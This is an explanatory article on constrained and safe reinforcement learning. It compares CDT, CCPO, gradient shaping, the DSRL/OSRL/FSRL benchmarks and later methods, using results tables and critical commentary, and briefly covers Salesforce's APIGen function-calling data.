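Liu and colleagues tested CDT on Run and Circle tasks like those in the robustness experiments. They recorded the data while training an online Lagrangian method and gradually raising its cost limit, which gave episodes with a wide range of costs. They tested with a limit of 10, using three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed. The table scales rewards so that 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 100 the best.

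| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cloning safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |

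Adding a cost target to the Decision Transformer is not enough to keep it within the cost limit. CDT met the limit on every task with relabelling and broke it on every task without, though relabelling lowered the reward by 2 points. The stochastic policy also matters. A deterministic CDT had an average cost of 4.55, although most of that came from a cost of 17.53 on Car-Run. The entropy term made little difference.

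The closest competitor to CDT is a policy that imitates only the safe episodes. It is simpler and has a lower cost, but earns 12 points less. More than half of that gap comes from Drone-Run, where CDT earned 64 and the imitation policy earned 33. On Car-Run the two were less than 2 points apart. Imitating safe episodes is therefore a sensible first choice when the limit is fixed and the safe data already contain good performances.

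BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ are offline methods that estimate cost with a critic. CPQ's cost was almost zero on three tasks but reached 9.67 times the limit on Drone-Circle and 4.28 times the limit on Drone-Run. This pattern fits the argument about biased cost estimates, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the bias, so other weaknesses of these methods may also be responsible.

### Changing the limit, and what a target can promise

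Liu and colleagues tested CDT's main purpose by varying the target cost while keeping the trained policy and the target reward fixed. The actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it, levelling off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. With targets that high, a cloned policy that received the limit as an extra input did worse. Its cost rose sharply on Car-Run, and its reward fell on other tasks. Liu and colleagues also fixed the target cost and kept raising the target reward. CDT stayed within the limit with relabelling, but without it the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit.

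CDT may still exceed the cost target it is given. Liu and colleagues say that it has no rigorous safety guarantee, that badly chosen targets can still harm its performance, and that it needs immediate reward and cost readings during deployment. Those readings could be hard to get outside a simulator, where a robot may not immediately detect that it has damaged something.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain when a request is likely to fail. They analyse an ideal version of CDT, without relabelling, that has unlimited data and a perfect network. Let α be the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded episode matches the requested reward and cost. Let H be the episode length and δ the largest chance that a step has an unpredictable outcome. The gap between request and result is then at most a constant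 times:

δ(1/α + 2)H²

If 2% of episodes match the request, the bracket equals 52. If 0.1% match, it equals 1,002, so the permitted gap is about 19 times as large. Requests for high reward at low cost are often the rarest in the data, so they are the least dependable. Safety requires a limit on how far the actual cost can rise above the target, but the theorem's inequality for cost only limits how far it can fall below.

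*SaFormer* (2023), a similar sequence model from just before CDT, met 11 of 12 cost limits on recordings of a simulated running robot. It failed only at the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, which had 202 episodes. CDT's results were weaker in a broader test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where it stayed within a cost limit of 10 on only 16 of 38 tasks.

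Part of the difficulty is that CDT treats the cost limit as a target to match rather than an upper bound. If the limit is 10, a cost of 4 is also acceptable. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by discarding unsafe episodes and relabelling the rest with the limit itself, so that every safe episode has the same target.

### Learning online for limits not seen before

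A robot that can practise could in principle train under every cost limit it might need, but this takes a lot of data. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed CCPO, a two-part method that collects data under a few limits and generalises to others.

The first part is a critic that separates the situation from the limit:

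Q(s, a | κ) = ψ(s, a) · z(κ)

The vector ψ describes the state and action, and z describes the effect of the limit. Suppose ψ is (4, 2) for some action, and z is (1, 0.5) at a limit of 20 and (1, 1.5) at a limit of 40. The estimates are then 5 and 7. If z changes smoothly, it should be about (1, 1) at a limit of 30, which gives an estimate of 6 without any data from that limit. CCPO learns such critics for both reward and cost.

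The second part of CCPO adapts CVPO. The cost limit κ is a constant in the convex problem that CVPO solves in its E-step, so CCPO can solve that problem for many limits using the same critics. It then trains one policy network, which takes κ as an input, to imitate all the solutions. Unlike CDT's policy, this one doesn't subtract incurred costs from the limit during an episode, so it can't become more conservative after high costs early on.

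Yao and colleagues prove that violations at new limits shrink as the number of training limits grows, provided the critics split in this way and z is close to a polynomial in κ. In their experiments, they trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table compares CCPO with two simpler approaches. "Blended TRPO" trains separate policies with a Lagrange multiplier and mixes the two whose limits are closest to the new one. "SAC with limit" is an off-policy multiplier method that receives the limit as an extra input. Excess cost is the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit, counted as zero when it doesn't.

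| Task | CCPO: reward / excess cost | Blended TRPO: reward / excess cost | SAC with limit: reward / excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.6 | 699 / 4.5 | 774 / 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.6 | 461 / 7.8 | 332 / 12.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.3 | 381 / 6.6 | 694 / 13.2 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.2 | 462 / 48.0 | 356 / 8.7 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.1 | 630 / 0.2 | 616 / 8.5 |

In a separate comparison of data efficiency, Yao and colleagues average results over the first four tasks. CCPO gets a reward of 552 and an excess cost of 0.69, while blended TRPO trained at three limits gets 501 and 16.72. Training the blended policies at six limits only reduced their excess cost to 12.49. The averages leave out Ant-Run, where the blended policies were safer. Including it changes the excess cost to about 1.2 for CCPO and 13.4 for the blended policies trained at three limits. CCPO still has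 a large advantage, though much of it comes from Drone-Run.

The split critic was important for safety on the harder tasks. Without it, excess cost rose from 0.3 to 8.7 on Drone-Circle and from 3.1 to 10.7 on Ant-Run, but barely changed on Ball-Circle. CCPO still exceeds some limits, and averaging the excess over 13 limits obscures how large it is relative to each one. An excess of 3.1 is nearly a third of a limit of 10 but less than 5% of a limit of 70. CCPO also trains more slowly than multiplier methods because it solves a convex problem for each limit.

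### Several limits at once

Real tasks often have more than one safety rule. A car, for example, must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. One approach is to give each rule its own cost, limit and multiplier, and add up the penalties. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways this can go wrong during training. Both depend on the gradient of each cost, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises that cost fastest.

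Two constraints are redundant if their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Rules against speeding and against leaving the track may both make a car slow down, so adding their penalties makes it too cautious. Constraints conflict if their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, as with a maximum and a minimum speed. The policy can then get stuck near its starting point, because moving either way incurs a penalty. These relationships can change as the policy changes. Yao and colleagues accept that adding all the penalties should lead to the best policy in principle, so the problem is reaching that policy during training.

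Their method, gradient shaping, chooses which penalty to apply at each update:

1. Put the constraints in random order and place the first in a candidate set.
2. Go through the others in turn. Add each one only if its gradient is neither too similar nor too opposed to that of any constraint already in the set. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
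3. Pick one constraint from the set at random, and multiply its penalty gradient by the size of the set divided by the total number of constraints.

Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between the collision and speeding gradients, −0.2 between collision and minimum speed, and −0.8 between speeding and minimum speed, with cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5. If speeding comes first, it excludes both of the others, and the update uses a third of the speeding gradient. If collision comes first, it excludes only speeding, and the update uses two-thirds of either the collision or the minimum-speed gradient. The order is random, so no constraint stays excluded merely because of its place in the list.

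Yao and colleagues tested the method with four Lagrangian algorithms, and the table shows averages over all four. Cost is the normalised cost of whichever constraint the policy violated most. Drone-Circle had boundary and maximum-speed constraints, which are likely to be redundant. Car-Circle also had a minimum-speed constraint, which introduced a conflict.

| Penalty applied | Drone-Circle, two constraints: reward / cost | Car-Circle, three constraints: reward / cost |
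|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 230 / 0.84 | 22 / 2.94 |
| One at random | 425 / 2.21 | 213 / 1.46 |
| The most violated | 242 / 0.84 | 5 / 2.73 |
| Gradient shaping | 367 / 0.92 | 197 / 0.72 |

On Drone-Circle, applying every penalty was safe but earned over a third less reward than gradient shaping. On Car-Circle, it was unsafe and also earned less reward. Picking one constraint at random earned slightly more reward than gradient shaping but was unsafe on both tasks, so the filtering step improves safety.

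The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a harder task where a car had to reach goals, gradient shaping earned a reward of 31 with two constraints, with a cost of 1.11, but only 2 with three constraints, with a cost of 0.98. The convergence proof shows only that the gradient that drives costs down becomes small on average, up to an error that grows with the number of excluded constraints. This doesn't ensure that the policy meets its limits. Comparing gradients also takes extra computation.

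*CORMA* (2026) starts from CDT to address offline learning with several constraints, which Yao and colleagues left to future work. A model like CDT needs another target for each added constraint. Fewer recorded episodes will match all the targets at once, so results should become less reliable as constraints are added, based on the analysis by Bai and colleagues.

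## Comparing methods on shared data: the DSRL, OSRL and FSRL releases, and later data for language agents

CDT's developers recorded the data for its five-task result themselves. Comparing offline methods fairly requires shared data, cost limits and scoring rules, but D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL datasets, includes no costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) filled this gap with three open-source packages. FSRL trains the policies that generate data, DSRL holds the datasets, and OSRL implements the offline methods that learn from them.

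### Generating the data

FSRL contains seven online algorithms, including CVPO, constrained policy optimization and four methods with a Lagrange multiplier. Two of the multiplier methods learn off-policy but adjust the multiplier using only the current policy's episodes. Adjusting it from old data may work poorly, according to FSRL's *fast safe rl* page, and off-policy multiplier methods did have trouble in the CVPO experiments. According to the same page, Safety Gym's version of constrained policy optimization exceeds its safety limits, although the algorithm is safe on most tasks with better code and settings. Comparisons with the faulty version may therefore have made other methods look better than they were.

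For each task, Liu and colleagues trained several of these algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded the episodes. They kept the policies' actions fairly random throughout, because a policy that becomes predictable too early can't adapt when the limit changes. For the driving tasks, they also varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver.

They then applied a density filter, which places each episode on a plot of total reward against total cost and deletes episodes where the plot is crowded. Suppose 500 episodes have a reward near 60 and a cost near 8, while three have a reward near 90 and a cost near 10. Cutting the 500 to 50 raises the rare episodes' share of the data from 0.6% to nearly 6%. This gives a learner more varied examples, but the data no longer show how often a policy achieves each result. If the three episodes were lucky, the filtered data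 make that luck look nearly ten times as common as it was. Two episodes with the same totals may also contain different behaviour, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the deleted episodes may not have been redundant.

The final collection has over 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks in three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | Episodes | Cost limits tested | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
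| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 | A point robot or car navigates past hazards (16 tasks), or a robot moves forward under a speed limit (5 tasks) |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 | A ball, car, drone or ant does the Run and Circle tasks |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 | A car drives in traffic, with costs for collisions, speeding and leaving the road |

DSRL also provides three optional filters that make a dataset harder or less complete. They are deterministic, so researchers who choose the same settings get the same data.

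The first filter reduces the number of training episodes. This raised costs for most methods, especially CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian, but affected CDT less. The second removes episodes from a chosen region of the reward–cost plot. Deleting the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half leaves a "tempting" dataset, in which the highest-reward episodes also have high costs. On BulletSafetyGym, training on this dataset usually produced policies with high reward and high cost. Deleting the high-reward episodes from the high-cost half tended to make policies safer.

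The third filter adds misleading outliers by relabelling up to 10% of high-cost episodes as having low cost and high reward. A real dataset might contain such errors if a sensor failed to register collisions. CPQ was among the methods that performed badly with these outliers, with much lower reward and higher cost on SafetyGymnasium.

### Running and reading a comparison

A standard comparison tests each method at three cost limits, with three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed at each limit, or 180 episodes per task. Most methods need a new policy for each limit, so they require nine training runs per task. CDT needs only three because the same policy can accept any of the three limits.

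Rewards are scaled as in the CDT results, except that the best recorded total counts as 1 instead of 100, and a policy's score can fall outside the range. Liu and colleagues judge safety first and compare rewards only among safe policies, so a method with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1.3 ranks below one with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.8. They also propose testing whether methods can handle incomplete data and outliers, but the main results cover only safety and reward.

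The published scores average over the three limits, which can hide a violation. Suppose a policy has these results:

| Cost limit | Measured cost | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.9 |

The policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. For readers who need the limit of 10, only the row for that limit is relevant.

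The scores also overstate what a user could achieve from recordings. Liu and colleagues tuned each method's settings by running its policies in the simulator, to measure the method's best performance. An engineer who uses offline RL because trial runs are dangerous can't do this. The researchers also tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40, the loosest one for BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, so performance at stricter limits may suffer.

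### How CDT compares with copying safe episodes

The 2023 preprint's main table covered 23 representative tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) then published a journal version under the same title, with a main table covering all 38. The averages changed as follows, with reward first and normalised cost second:

| Simulator | CDT, 2023 | CDT, 2024 | Cloning safe episodes, 2023 | Cloning safe episodes, 2024 |
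|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.34 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

The scores on individual tasks did not change, and the preprint's appendix already listed them for all 38 tasks. The choice of tasks mattered most on MetaDrive, where cloning safe episodes appeared unsafe in 2023 and safe in 2024. The 2023 average covered only three driving tasks. Cloning had costs of 0.14 and 0.21 on two of them but 3.25 on the third, a hard road with sparse traffic.

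Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way as averages over limits, so the next table counts the tasks on which each method stayed within the limit. It uses the 2024 results, still averaged over the three limits. BEAR-Lagrangian is another offline critic method with a multiplier. COptiDICE instead estimates how often a new policy would visit each recorded situation.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | SafetyGymnasium: reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost |
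|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe episodes | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| Cloning all episodes | 7 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |

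Liu and colleagues conclude that CDT generally gets higher rewards while staying safe, and that it outperforms a policy cloned from safe episodes on most tasks. The result is closer under their own rule of judging safety first. CDT wins on 18 tasks, where it stays within the limit and cloning either exceeds it or gets less reward. Cloning wins on 15, they tie on one, and both exceed the limit on four. Cloning is the better default when the limit is fixed and violations are unacceptable. CDT's higher rewards are attractive when the limit must change or when the policy can be checked in a simulator.

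This result is much weaker for CDT than the earlier one, in which it met the limit on all five tasks. Those five tasks are all in BulletSafetyGym, and CDT passes them again here, but it fails the other three BulletSafetyGym tasks, two with a ball and one with an ant. The original five tasks were therefore not representative.

Random starting positions probably explain many of CDT's failures on SafetyGymnasium. In a Goal task, the robot sometimes starts with a clear path to the goal, so even a reckless policy can record the kind of lucky episode that misleads CDT. The scores fit this explanation, since CDT passed all five speed-limit tasks, which involve little randomness, but only three of the 12 Goal, Button and Push tasks. Cloning passed 11 of those 12, perhaps because it doesn't aim for an unusually high reward.

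Episode length may matter too. The Circle tasks have almost the same rules in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, but a car's episode lasts 500 steps in SafetyGymnasium and 300 in BulletSafetyGym. CDT's normalised cost for the car was 1.73 and 2.53 on the two SafetyGymnasium versions, and 0.95 on the BulletSafetyGym version. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer episodes make training harder, although they did not vary the length alone.

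### Why the Q-learning methods swing between timid and unsafe

BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian and CPQ are Q-learning methods, which use critics to choose actions. Their results vary widely across tasks. BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was 18 times the limit on one speed-limit task and 0.17 times the limit on another. CPQ's cost reached 12.5 times the limit on a Button task. On MetaDrive, CPQ incurred almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode.

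Liu and colleagues blame the biased cost estimates discussed in the CDT paper. An online multiplier method can correct this bias because it measures the cost of real episodes and raises the penalty when that cost is too high. Offline, the multiplier depends only on the critic's estimate, so the penalty can fall towards zero for an unsafe policy or keep rising for a safe one. CPQ can also be conservative because it treats actions unlike those in the data as unsafe.

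The benchmark doesn't measure the critics' errors either. Cloning every recorded episode, which involves no critic, produced costs about as high as BCQ-Lagrangian's, so some of the violations may come from the behaviour in the data instead.

### Later methods tested on the benchmark

Researchers still use the datasets and code, but they often change the test. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents O3SRL, a method that can use different offline RL algorithms as its base. It keeps DSRL's three seeds and 20 episodes but tests only on BulletSafetyGym, at a single limit of 5. This is half the strictest limit in the original protocol, so its scores can't be compared with those in the 2024 table. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* copies some baseline scores from the benchmark and reproduces others, which saves computation,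 but the baselines may not all have been tuned the same way.

*OSIL* (2026) addresses a setting in which the learner must infer safety from examples of undesirable behaviour. It compares its method with OSRL's version of CDT, which has the advantage of seeing the reward and cost labels. The test by Chen and colleagues is closer to the original, but uses a single limit of 10. CDT passed 16 tasks in their test and 21 in the original, perhaps because the original averaged results over looser limits as well, which can hide failures at a strict one.

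*CORMA* makes a larger change, giving each task two or three cost limits. It trains a separate network for each constraint to predict what reward is feasible, whereas CDT relies on the operator's target reward. It then combines the predictions, with more confident ones counting for more. With equal weights, a prediction of 60 with a variance of 25 and a prediction of 90 with a variance of 100 give a combined estimate of 66. Another network adjusts the weights according to the situation and the remaining cost allowances. CORMA also replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows more slowly with the length of its input.

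The table compares CORMA with a version of CDT adapted to several constraints, on ten tasks from BulletSafetyGym and SafetyGymnasium. Rewards run from 0 to 100, and cost is the normalised cost of the worst-violated constraint.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within every limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 85.0 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 84.0 | 1.02 | 6 of 10 |
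| CORMA without reward prediction | 69.9 | 1.11 | 4 of 10 |
| CDT for several constraints | 77.4 | 1.37 | 1 of 10 |

Predicting a feasible reward accounts for much of the improvement, and Mamba helps with safety. These results don't show how CORMA would perform on the original single-limit tasks. Cloning safe episodes, the most dependable method in the 2024 results, stayed within every limit on only one of CORMA's ten tasks, so the two tests differ greatly.

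### Limitations and maintenance

All three simulators simplify the world, and Liu and colleagues warn that researchers may design methods that suit only these environments. They ask for more datasets, ideally from real robots and vehicles, and for tests that include changing environments and adversarial attacks. The benchmark doesn't apply the sensor perturbations from Liu's earlier work, so a method can pass every task and still become unsafe when a sensor is slightly wrong.

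The packages remain available but seem to receive little maintenance. In October 2026, version 0.1.0 was still the only release of DSRL on the Python Package Index. In June 2025, the *safe-rl* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source code, listed the last change to OSRL as nine months old and the last change to FSRL as eight months old. Some people still install OSRL, and pepy.tech's *osrl-lib* page counted 105 downloads in a month in mid-2026, including automated ones. OSRL offers trained policies for all the datasets, so a researcher can check an installation against known results before testing a new method.

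### Training data for language agents at Salesforce

At Salesforce, Liu turned to data for language models that call functions, such as a weather service or a booking system. In 2024 Liu, Hoang and colleagues presented APIGen, which asks a language model to write user requests along with the function calls that should answer them. It then applies three checks in order:

1. The format check rejects calls with invalid syntax, unknown functions or missing arguments.
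2. The execution check runs the calls and rejects any that fail.
3. The semantic check asks another language model whether the calls and their results answer the request.

A call that requests the weather in London when the user asked about Paris passes the first two checks but should fail the third. Liu and colleagues applied the process to 3,673 functions and released 60,000 examples.

Salesforce used such data to train its xLAM models. In July 2024, a version with 7 billion parameters scored about 88% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, ahead of several versions of GPT-4. Much stronger models have since appeared.

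APIGen-MT extended the method in 2025 to conversations with several turns. It first creates a task with a known correct sequence of actions. Automatic checks and a panel of language models review both. A simulated user then gradually reveals the task to an agent, and APIGen-MT keeps the conversations that reach the correct outcome. The largest xLAM-2 model trained on this data completed 56% of tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

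These checks test whether the training data is correct and do not impose a cost limit. A harmful call, such as one that deletes a customer's records, would pass all three if it matched the request.
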